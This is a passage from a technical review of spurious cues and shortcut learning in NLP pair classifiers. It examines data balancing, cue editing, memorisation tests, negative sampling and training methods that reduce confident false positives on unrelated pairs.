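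Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that individual words will nearly always be correlated with labels, so a correlation alone doesn't identify a problem. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can be correlated with the label even if changing the word wouldn't change the label, and that the label can depend on a word uncorrelated with it. Deciding which correlations matter therefore takes knowledge of the task.

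Some of the correlations described above support this objection. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a sound inference from "dog", so removing every pair with that cue might also remove something the model should learn. Namjoo and colleagues note that true answers in TruthfulQA often contain a negation because the questions are about misconceptions. Answer type is similar, since a real answer to a "when" question usually contains a date.

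### Balancing the training data

If a cue in the training data causes a model's errors, a model trained on data without the cue should behave differently. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) tried this with COPA, a test of cause and effect. In one item, a woman hummed to herself, and the model must choose whether the cause was that she was in a good mood, which is correct, or that she was nervous.

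RoBERTa scored 59.6% when it was given only the two choices, although a model should need the premise to choose between them. In 21.2% of the training items, the word "a" appeared in only one of the choices, and that choice was correct 57.5% of the time.

To make such words useless, Kavumba and colleagues wrote a mirrored version of each training item, with the same two choices but a new premise that makes the other one correct. In the mirrored version of the example, the woman trembled, so the correct cause is that she was nervous. Every choice is now right once and wrong once, so no word in the choices can predict the answer by itself.

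They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the original and balanced data, then tested them on COPA's original test set. They called a test item easy if a model that saw only the choices got it right in all three training runs.

| Training data | BERT: easy / hard | RoBERTa: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 500 items | 83.9% / 71.9% | 91.6% / 85.3% |
| Balanced, 500 items | 76.8% / 72.8% | 87.4% / 85.4% |
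| Balanced, 1,000 items | 74.7% / 74.4% | 88.9% / 89.0% |

With 500 items of either kind, BERT's gap between easy and hard items fell from 12 points to 4. The test items were the same, so the 12-point gap can't be due only to the hard items being harder to understand. BERT must have gained most of its advantage on the easy items from cues in the original training data. This is better evidence than the easy and hard scores for SNLI, because the training data there never changed.

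According to the paper's abstract, RoBERTa doesn't appear to rely on the cues. But RoBERTa's gap also shrank, from 6.3 points to 2.0, so it probably used them a little.

Mirroring removes only cues within the choices, so a cue that depends on how the two texts fit together can remain. For example, if we balanced WikiQA by pairing each answer sentence with a question it doesn't answer, a model could still tell the pairs apart by matching types whenever the new question asked for a different type. To remove this cue, the new question would have to ask for the same type of thing as the old one.

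### Editing a cue out with UNMASK

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, finds possible cues and then edits them out of the model's input. It works in five steps, starting here from 5,000 MNLI training pairs with equal numbers of each label:

1. GPT-4o reads pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
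2. GPT-4o and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, check and repair the code. After the system merged similar patterns, 172 remained.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that are associated with a label in 70% of the pairs, and a second test checks them on the other 30%. The system drops patterns that are too common, too weak or redundant, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. The system checks whether the trained classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present and that label is wrong. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
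5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label is still correct.

Ravuru and Srivastava then compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. They counted a cue as confirmed if the average probability fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The table gives the average change for BERT in percentage points.

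| Pattern | Label | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all the different words in the pair | Entailment | −11.4 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 | Both |
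| Only one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradiction | −8.6 | Both |
| The hypothesis has a negation word | Contradiction | −7.9 | Both |
| The sentences have opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | −10.1 | BERT |
| The premise has "there", "is", "are" or "was", and the hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | −6.8 | BERT |
| The premise has "and", "but" or "however", and the hypothesis has "never" or "always" | Contradiction | −6.7 | BERT |
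| The premise has "always", "all" or "every", and the hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | −7.4 | Neither |

They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. Both models had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone couldn't have revealed this difference.

The unconfirmed cue in the last row has the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model won't necessarily use a cue that correlates strongly with a label. That may be true, but this cue is poor evidence for it, because BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the confirmed cues. The drop was not statistically significant because the test had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation words.

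The confirmed effects may also be overestimated. A reviewer read 50 of the edited inference pairs and found that 45 kept their label and five were borderline. If an edit changes the correct label, even a perfect model would lower the probability it gives the original label, and an 80-point drop on a tenth of the pairs would lower the average by eight points. The edits can also change other features of the sentences, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. But for three of the cues, the same edits moved RoBERTa's probability by less than three points, so faulty edits are unlikely to explain all of BERT's response.

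Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on film reviews. Words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive reviews, but none of the 13 cues they could test had a significant effect on BERT, and the average changes were under one point. They expected this, since such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The edits also had to preserve each review's sentiment, so the new wording presumably expressed the same opinion. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on particular words, but it may still depend on positive words in general.

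If BERT uses the confirmed cues on MNLI, making them less useful in training should improve its results on HANS, the test of false inferences from shared words. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT alongside a small model that received only the cues as input, so that learning them helped BERT less. They also reweighted the training pairs so that the cues no longer predicted the label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.08 points. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. However, BERT's HANS score varied by more than four points between training runs, and 65% is not far above chance.

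UNMASK could look for some forms of type matching, for example with a line of code that checks whether the question begins with "when" and the sentence contains a four-digit year. But removing the year from a true answer would usually remove the answer and so change the label. The test would therefore have to edit non-matching pairs, where removing a date leaves the label the same.

### Shortcuts or memorisation?

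Large language models complicate these tests because their training data may include the benchmark. If a model still gives the right label after an edit, it may be using a cue that the edit left in place or recognising the item from training. To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, along with fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa.

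They deleted every noun from MNLI and ANLI and calculated how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score before deletion − chance)

Chance is 33.3% with three labels. A model that fell from 90% to 60% would keep 47% of its performance.

Without nouns, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

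Some of the models also began to give the same answer to almost everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns. It kept only 22% of its performance as measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this preference.

If memorisation explained the results, models should do better on damaged items whose text was in their training data. The training data for OLMo, a family of open models, is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of it. They found premises from 21% of the MNLI items and over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, yet the models did much better on damaged MNLI items. They also made 80 comparisons between items with and without a premise in the data. Only seven showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions.

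If shortcuts explained the results, models should do better on items with words removed when a cue remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to find MNLI items with such cues. When nouns were removed, the larger OLMo model lost 7.5 fewer points on these items than on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not" and "never", it lost more points on the items with cues. Two other open models showed the same reversal. The remaining models showed no consistent pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost more on the items with cues when nouns were removed.

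The most convincing evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and others under instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range of R across the models.

| Words left in the text | MNLI style | Without the best-known cues |
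|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When only the nouns were missing, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without the cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed for all seven models tested this way. No model could have memorised these items. The items without the cues had longer hypotheses, but if length alone made them easier or harder to damage, we would expect the same order in both tests.

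The models used the cues but didn't need them. With nothing deleted, every model correctly classified at least 93% of the items that lacked the best-known cues. One limitation is that a single volunteer checked most of the labels.

A model can also do well on damaged text because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical test, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone had done no better than guessing the most common answer, so the most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biology.

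### A two-by-two test for answer type

To test whether a classifier matches answer types on unrelated pairs, we would have to vary topic and answer type separately. For example, the question could be "Where was the telescope invented?"

| | Names a place | Names no place |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | "The telescope soon became popular in Venice." | "The telescope soon became popular with sailors." |
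| Unrelated | "The violin soon became popular in Venice." | "The violin soon became popular with sailors." |

None of the four sentences answers the question, so a good classifier should reject them all. The table below gives invented average logits for four kinds of classifier.

| What the classifier does | On topic, place | On topic, no place | Unrelated, place | Unrelated, no place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
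| Matches types on any topic | −1 | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| Matches types only on the right topic | −1 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Ignores type | −3 | −3 | −8 | −8 |
| Accepts unrelated pairs by default | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns matter most. If unrelated sentences score higher when they name a place, that supports type matching. If the two scores are the same, and the test is large enough to detect a small difference, type matching can't explain the errors on unrelated pairs. A classifier in the second row would use answer type in WikiQA's own candidate lists but wouldn't make this kind of mistake.

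A higher score for the Venice sentence could also mean that the classifier prefers sentences with names, whatever the question. To rule this out, we can add the question "When was the telescope invented?" and the sentence "The violin soon became popular in 1650." The effect of matching types is then

effect = ½ × [z(where, Venice) − z(where, 1650) + z(when, 1650) − z(when, Venice)]

where z is the logit for a question and a sentence. If the four logits, in that order, are −6, −8, −6.5 and −7.5, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A general preference for sentences with years would add the same amount to both logits for 1650, and the two would cancel out.

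We couldn't work out from an average effect of 1.5 how many confident false positives type matching causes, because these errors are so rare. We would need to count errors in a full all-pairs test. Suppose that in the 17 million WikiQA pairs, 30% of the sentences contain the right type, and the classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of those and one in 30,000 of the rest. It would make about 510 errors on sentences with the right type and 397 on the others. The total, about 907, is close to the 840 errors that BERT made.

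In this example, 56% of the false positives contain the right type, which would fit Mussmann and colleagues' remark that false positives often do. But the sentences with the right type would still have produced 170 errors at the lower error rate. Type matching would account for the other 340, or 37% of all false positives.

Software that tags people, places and dates could sort most of the sentences for such a count. At the speed that Reimers and Gurevych estimated, one graphics processor could score all 17 million pairs in about 22 hours. Sentences that name places may also differ from others in length or subject. To test whether the place itself matters, we could replace it in some of the false positives with something of another type and see whether the classifier still accepts the sentence. Because these sentences were chosen for their unusually high scores, almost any edit might lower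 those scores, so a fair comparison would include edits to some other part of the sentence.

The closest published experiments each leave out part of this design. Elazar and colleagues and Rajpurkar and colleagues didn't vary topic and type independently, and Lai and colleagues used only on-topic passages. Mussmann and colleagues had the pairs it requires but didn't count answer types.

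## What reduces the false positives?

Training on unrelated pairs has the clearest effect. When Mussmann and colleagues replaced QQP's original non-duplicates with random pairs in the training data, a BERT cross-encoder's average precision on all pairs rose from 2.4% to 16.4%. A bi-encoder reached 32.5% when they used its own scores to choose its training pairs in rounds. Other training methods target a particular cue and reduce errors on pairs that look alike, but the evidence for them doesn't cover unrelated pairs.

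### Labeling the pairs a model is unsure about

Because random pairs almost never match, active learning uses a partly trained model's scores to decide which pairs people should label next. The main version that Mussmann and colleagues tested, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs whose probability of matching is closest to 0.5. It works as follows:

1. Turn every text into a vector with BERT, before any fine-tuning, and label the 2,048 pairs with the most similar vectors. This is the seed set.
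2. Train a bi-encoder on all the pairs labeled so far. Then keep the vectors fixed and refit the two numbers that turn a cosine into a probability.
3. Compute new vectors and find each question's nearest neighbours: 1,000 for QQP and 100 for WikiQA.
4. Among these neighbours, choose the unlabeled pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5.
5. Label them, add them to the training data and return to step 2. Each batch is one and a half times as large as the one before.

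QQP had ten batches, including the seed set, for a total of 232,100 labels. WikiQA had four, for a total of 16,640. Both totals are slightly smaller than the original training sets.

Step 3 depends on using a bi-encoder. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych estimated, a cross-encoder would need more than five years on one graphics processor to score all 38 billion pairs of QQP's training questions. A bi-encoder is much faster, and because its probability always rises with the cosine, the nearest neighbours are also the most likely matches. Since almost all pairs are clear non-matches, even a pair with a probability of 0.5 is among the most similar. The whole procedure took about nine hours on one processor for QQP.

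The researchers simulated labeling by looking up labels they had already inferred from the original data, which let them compare several ways of choosing pairs without labeling new ones. The table gives average precision on all test pairs.

| Training data | Matches in it (QQP / WikiQA) | Bi-encoder, QQP | Bi-encoder, WikiQA | Cross-encoder, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 124,625 / 1,040 | 15.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
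| Random pairs | 1 / 1 | 2.8% | 1.3% | – |
| Most similar pairs before fine-tuning | 16,422 / 169 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Highest-scoring pairs, in rounds | 103,181 / 757 | 32.4% | 15.1% | – |
| Most uncertain pairs, in rounds | 87,594 / 742 | 32.5% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Some of the matches, random non-matches | 87,594 / 742 | 19.0% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| All the matches, random non-matches | 124,625 / 1,040 | 22.2% | 9.1% | – |

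Choosing pairs in rounds also required fewer labels. On QQP's development set, a model trained on 16,640 labeled pairs chosen by uncertainty sampling did better than one trained on 232,100 chosen as the most similar.

### Which change made the difference?

The cross-encoder's improvement from 2.4% to 16.4% is good evidence that many of its errors were caused by non-matches missing from its original training data. The new training set had fewer matches than the original and only slightly more non-matches (about 144,500 instead of 132,796). The main change was that the non-matches were random. At 20% recall, precision rose from 3.0% to 29.0%, reducing false matches from 281,000 to about 21,000.

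The comparison is even cleaner for the bi-encoder on WikiQA, because the last row of the table uses the same 1,040 matches as the original data, with 15,600 random non-matches in place of 19,320 from the right Wikipedia page. Average precision rose from 2.2% to 9.1%. At 20% recall, the number of false matches fell from roughly 8,300 to 370, and uncertainty sampling reduced it to about 120.

The toy model of topic and answer type helps explain why random pairs work. On-topic pairs always changed the bias b and the topic weight w_T by the same amount, but an unrelated pair changes only b, because its T is 0. With both kinds of pair, training can lower b and raise w_T while keeping their sum at −4.6, which leaves the scores of on-topic pairs unchanged. If b falls to −10 and w_T rises to 5.4, an unrelated sentence with the right answer type has a logit of −10 + 4.6 = −5.4, and its probability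 drops from 0.91 to 0.0045.

Random pairs must have taught BERT something similarly general. The original cross-encoder wrongly accepted about one pair in 30,000 at the 20% recall threshold, so a sample of 144,500 random pairs would contain only about five such errors. Training on the random pairs removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches, which correcting five individual errors couldn't have done.

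Architecture has a less consistent effect. The bi-encoder's large lead on QQP with the original data shrank to 19.0% against 16.4% when training included random non-matches. Its main advantage on QQP may therefore be that it performs better when the training data lacks unrelated pairs. On WikiQA it had no such advantage, even with the original data.

The cross-encoder did worse when trained on the uncertain pairs (8.9%) than on random ones, probably because the procedure chose pairs that targeted the bi-encoder's weaknesses. If a bi-encoder gives two unrelated questions similar vectors, they become neighbours, and the procedure may select the pair for labelling. But a cross-encoder may wrongly match unrelated questions that are not neighbours. Training on the most similar pairs gave the cross-encoder only 1.9%, though that set also had far fewer matches.

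Mussmann and colleagues also read some of the bi-encoder's apparent false matches on QQP's development set. After uncertainty sampling, only 32% of those they checked among the nearby pairs were real errors, and the random sample of other pairs contained no apparent errors. Correcting the labels raised the estimated precision at 20% recall from 55.1% to 79.3%. Some of the matches counted as errors were therefore real duplicates with wrong inferred labels. The training data presumably contained some wrong labels too, so using real annotators might have produced a better model.

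Drawing random matches, as in the last two rows of the table, requires knowing which pairs match before collecting any data, so Mussmann and colleagues don't count it as a fair competitor to active learning. But this isn't a problem for a developer who already has a dataset like QQP. Random non-matches are easy to collect, because a random sample of 144,500 pairs would include a real duplicate only about half the time.

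The published comparison does not include a cross-encoder trained on WikiQA with random non-matches. That experiment would test the role of answer type most directly, because the suspected type-matching errors came from a WikiQA cross-encoder.

### Random and hard negatives

In search, a negative is a training text that doesn't match the query. A hard negative is one that a model still ranks high for the query, and a random negative is usually about something else. Many systems also use in-batch negatives, which are texts that belong to other queries in the same training batch. They take little extra compute, and most are unrelated to the query.

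A model trained only on random negatives does poorly on close decisions. *CrossQ* (2026) describes a retriever that stores texts in compressed form and compares its performance when trained with negatives from different sources. Performance is measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results.

| Source of negatives | Score on MS MARCO, a set of web queries |
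|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.352 |
| Other queries in the batch | 0.368 |
| BM25's top 100 | 0.378 |
| BM25's top 1,000 | 0.381 |
| Top 1,000 from a stronger model | 0.386 |

This result seems to conflict with that of the QQP cross-encoder, which did best with random non-matches, but the two scores measure different things. The search score depends on the few passages that compete for the top ranks, while rare errors among billions of unrelated pairs also lower average precision on all pairs. A developer who wants to do well on both scores has a reason to mix the two kinds of non-matches.

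*Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) uses equal numbers of random and hard negatives to train a reranker for text and images. The random negatives are meant to help the model generalise, and the hard ones to improve its ranking, though the very hardest are likely to be unlabelled relevant documents, according to the paper. In *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, Song and Lee (2026) use both kinds to train a model that scores whole sets of passages. Their negatives include correct sets with wrong passages added or right ones removed or replaced, as well as sets that belong to other queries. Qiu and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also supports mixing negatives, since DeBERTa did much better when its training data contained all five kinds of insufficient evidence.

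Other developers leave out random negatives. In *Beyond Recall Saturation*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers for Chinese legal search and considered random negatives too easy. They took about half of their negatives from the retriever's top 50 documents, 30% from ranks 51 to 150 and 20% from ranks 151 to 300, so even the "easy" negatives were documents the retriever had selected. Training had been unstable when they used only the hardest documents.

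Their results show that hard negatives can also make a reranker worse. After training with negatives chosen by the retriever, a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker placed 63.8% of the relevant documents in its top 30 on one legal benchmark, down from 78.8% before training. On another benchmark, the share rose slightly, from 62.7% to 64.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in two stages stayed about the same on the first benchmark and improved on the second. Every test reranked at most 300 retrieved documents, so the results don't show how these models score unrelated ones.

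The loss function matters as well. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained nine small transformers with six different objectives and had each one rerank 1,000 passages per query. Ordinary cross-entropy, the loss behind the QQP and WikiQA classifiers, did worst overall. One alternative was the hinge loss,

loss = max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ is the score of a relevant passage and s₋ is the score of an irrelevant one for the same query. With the same training passages, BERT's average quality score on 13 other search datasets was 49.1 with the hinge loss and 46.5 with cross-entropy.

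For duplicate detection, a drawback of the hinge loss is that it doesn't force the scores for different queries onto a common scale. Adding 5 to the score of every passage for one query leaves the loss unchanged. This is acceptable for a search engine, which only has to order the passages for each query. But a site looking for duplicates needs one threshold for all its questions, and average precision on all pairs also compares scores across questions.

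Morand and colleagues compared several training objectives using the same hard negatives. A simple hinge loss matched or beat more elaborate methods that train a reranker to imitate a large language model's rankings. They conclude that the choice of negatives matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

### True matches among the hard negatives

Negatives that are closer to the query are more likely to be relevant texts that nobody labeled. Morand and colleagues found that one training objective did very well with negatives drawn from a retriever's top 500 passages but had the lowest scores of all with negatives from the top 50. They attribute the low scores to unlabeled relevant passages.

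*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find relevant passages mislabeled as negatives. GPT-4o-mini checked each training query's hard negatives, and GPT-4o rechecked the queries with a possible match. In MS MARCO, more than half of the training queries had at least one hard negative that GPT-4o judged relevant, compared with about 3% in a dataset of scientific papers.

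Relabeling these passages as relevant raised a reranker's average score on 16 search datasets from 57.5 to 58.3. The gain was larger on the seven datasets with no data in the training mix, from 47.9 to 49.7. Retrievers gained more than rerankers, and for retrievers, relabeling also worked better than removing the passages.

The language model that does the relabeling can also match on answer type. When the question was which is a food magazine, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, GPT-4o accepted passages about *Food & Wine* and another food magazine, although neither was one of the choices. Relabeling such passages as matches would teach a reranker the error that developers want to remove. Thakur and colleagues don't say how common such mistakes are, but GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on 670 pairs was moderate at best (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

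Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, make the language model point to an answer. For each passage, it must copy out the words that help to answer the question or report that there are none. It then ranks the copied snippets:

- A negative whose snippet ranks above that of the labeled match becomes a match.
- A negative with a lower-ranked snippet leaves the training data.
- A negative with no snippet remains a negative.

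Retrievers trained on the result did better with both changes than with either alone. However, under the second rule, the filter could discard passages that contain a plausible wrong answer, because the instructions allow a snippet to be a partial answer or supporting evidence. Those passages teach a model that matching the answer type isn't enough, which is why SQuAD 2.0 required a plausible answer for every unanswerable question.

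### Product of experts

If developers already suspect a cue, they can train the main model alongside a small one that sees only that cue. For a pair classifier, a product of experts adds the two logits during training:

p = σ(z_main + z_cue)

This is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to add up to 1. After training, developers discard the cue model and use z_main alone.

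Suppose the cue model sees only whether a sentence contains the right answer type, and outputs 2.2 when it does. Before the main model has learned anything, p is 0.90. A matching pair with the right type then pushes z_main up with a strength of only 0.10, compared with 0.50 in ordinary training. A non-matching pair with the right type pushes it down with a strength of 0.90. The main model therefore learns little from pairs the cue model already predicts correctly and much more from pairs it gets wrong. UNMASK's training method, described earlier, uses the same principle.

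Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied a method of this name to SNLI. The cue model saw only the hypothesis. Its predictions don't enter a product, however. They set a weight for each training pair:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

Here c is the cue model's highest probability for any label, and ε is a small constant. Before rescaling, a pair with c = 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.2, and a pair with c = 0.4 gets about 4.

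| | Ordinary training | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SNLI | 89.30% | 89.10% |
| Agreement with the hypothesis-only model | 49.85% | 45.00% |

The weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not it is right. If "nobody" makes the model confidently predict contradiction but the correct label is entailment, the pair gets a low weight, even though such pairs are the best evidence against the cue. With a true product, that pair would strongly affect training.

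Mathew reports two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower one is compatible with its reported 45.0% agreement with the 89.1%-accurate model, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs. If the hypothesis-only model's accuracy is 45.8%, even a flawless model would agree with it 45.8% of the time, so the 45.0% agreement is little evidence that the more accurate model uses the same cues. But other hypothesis-only models get 67% to 69% on SNLI, so this one missed many of the dataset's cues. The paper's comparison of different exponents is a simulation.

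Using a product of experts requires suspecting a cue in advance, or at least having a model that relies on one. The SNLI results don't include a test on unrelated pairs, and the toy model gives reason to doubt that the method would help with them. In that model, a cue model for answer type would completely explain the on-topic labels, so the main model would give every pair 0.5, including the unrelated ones. Reweighting had the same limitation.

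### Mixing and rewriting examples

Interpolation doesn't require anyone to name the cue. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small model, on the assumption that it will learn mostly shortcuts. They treat the training examples it gets wrong as exceptions to those shortcuts. Then, while training the main model, they mix the vector of each ordinary example i with the vector of a random exception j that has the same label:

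z_i = (1 − λ) · f(x_i) + λ · f(x_j)

Here f(x) is the main model's vector for an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixture therefore takes at least half its content from the ordinary example, but has weaker shortcut features.

They trained BERT on QQP with several methods and tested it on PAWS. The last column gives the training time on MNLI.

| Method | Accuracy on QQP | Accuracy on PAWS | Training time |
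|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.2% | 33.8% | 4 hours |
| Product of experts | 89.1% | 51.3% | 6 hours |
| Interpolation | 89.8% | 56.9% | 5 hours |

Both methods help on PAWS with little loss of accuracy on QQP. But a model that rejected every pair in PAWS-QQP would score about 69%, so the classifier was still accepting far too many pairs. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data had raised BERT's score to 85.0%. When developers can collect examples of the missing kind, adding them seems to work much better than changing the training method.

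Interpolation works only if the training data contains some exceptions to the shortcut and the small model can find them. PAWS again tests only pairs that look alike. Mixing also can't create an unrelated pair from related ones. In the toy model, T is 1 for both examples, so it is 1 for any mixture of them.

Counterfactual revision uses people instead. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. The workers changed only the premise or only the hypothesis, and no more than necessary. For example, "The man has no glasses" contradicts a premise about a man with glasses, while "The man wears glasses" follows from it. Three other workers checked each new pair.

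The table compares BERT models trained on different data. The third model had 60 times as many examples as the other two.

| Training data | Original SNLI pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, four-fifths of them revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same amount of data, revision raised scores by 20 points on pairs with revised premises and lowered them by about 4 points on ordinary pairs. Even 500,000 original pairs didn't produce as high a score on revised premises. Some of the gain may come from the classifier learning how these workers edited, since the same effort produced the training and test revisions.

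The workers didn't need to know which cues a model uses, but they had to understand what decides the label. Each revision took about four minutes and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 per check. Revising all 1,040 matching sentences in WikiQA's training set would cost about $700 before checking. For a question about when a bridge opened, someone could use the method against type matching by changing "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge was repainted in 1932." But the revised sentence would still be about the bridge, and small edits rarely produce unrelated pairs. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test on unrelated pairs.

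### Safeguards when the model is in use

Developers can also keep unrelated pairs away from the classifier, usually by having a bi-encoder or BM25 select candidates first. Only about a third of the cross-encoder's false matches on QQP were nearby pairs. For the version with 8.2% precision at 20% recall, passing on only nearby pairs would raise precision to about 21%, assuming every true match it accepts is also nearby. About four in five accepted pairs would still be wrong.

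The drawback is that a classifier can't recover a match that the first step missed. Morand and colleagues measured how many relevant passages two retrievers placed in their top 1,000 on datasets unlike their training data. BM25 found 76.9% on average, and a neural retriever found 81.4%. In Li and colleagues' legal search, a large retriever's top 300 documents included 95.3% of the relevant ones on one benchmark, and a smaller retriever's included 91.9%. Longer lists include more matches but also give the classifier more unrelated texts to misjudge, as Jacob and colleagues found with rerankers.

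A second safeguard is to set the threshold using pairs like those the system will receive, where matches may be one in 190,000. The base-rate correction gives a starting point, but it can't account for the different kinds of non-match, so a direct test is safer. The test needs little labeling because nearly all random pairs are non-matches. Developers can score millions of them and read only the ones the classifier accepts.

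The sample has to be large. Suppose a site wants no more false matches than true ones at 20% recall in the QQP test. The classifier would find about 8,700 true matches among 8.5 billion pairs, so it could wrongly accept at most about one pair in a million. To be 95% sure of that, developers would have to score roughly three million random pairs without finding an error. A cross-encoder could do this in about four hours at the speed Reimers and Gurevych estimated. Developers would need a separate check on similar pairs, where errors are much more common.

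Strict thresholds exclude true matches. At a threshold that missed four in five duplicates (20% recall), the bi-encoder trained with uncertainty sampling had 60.2% precision. At the same recall, almost all of the original cross-encoder's matches were still false.

The last safeguard is to let the system abstain and leave the pair to a person or a slower model. Abstaining when the probability is close to 0.5 won't stop confident false positives. Abstaining when a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder disagree might catch more of them, because the two tend to make different mistakes on unrelated pairs. But it would also hold back true matches that only the cross-encoder can recognise, and it would fail when both models had learned the same cue from the same data.

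How much work abstention creates depends on the classifier. At 20% recall on QQP, a person checking every accepted pair would read fewer than two pairs per duplicate with the best bi-encoder and more than 30 with the original cross-encoder. A language model could instead check the bi-encoder's 14,400 accepted pairs one at a time in 2 to 20 hours, at half a second to five seconds per pair. But GPT-4o's answer to the question about food magazines shows that a language model can also accept a text because it contains the right type of thing.
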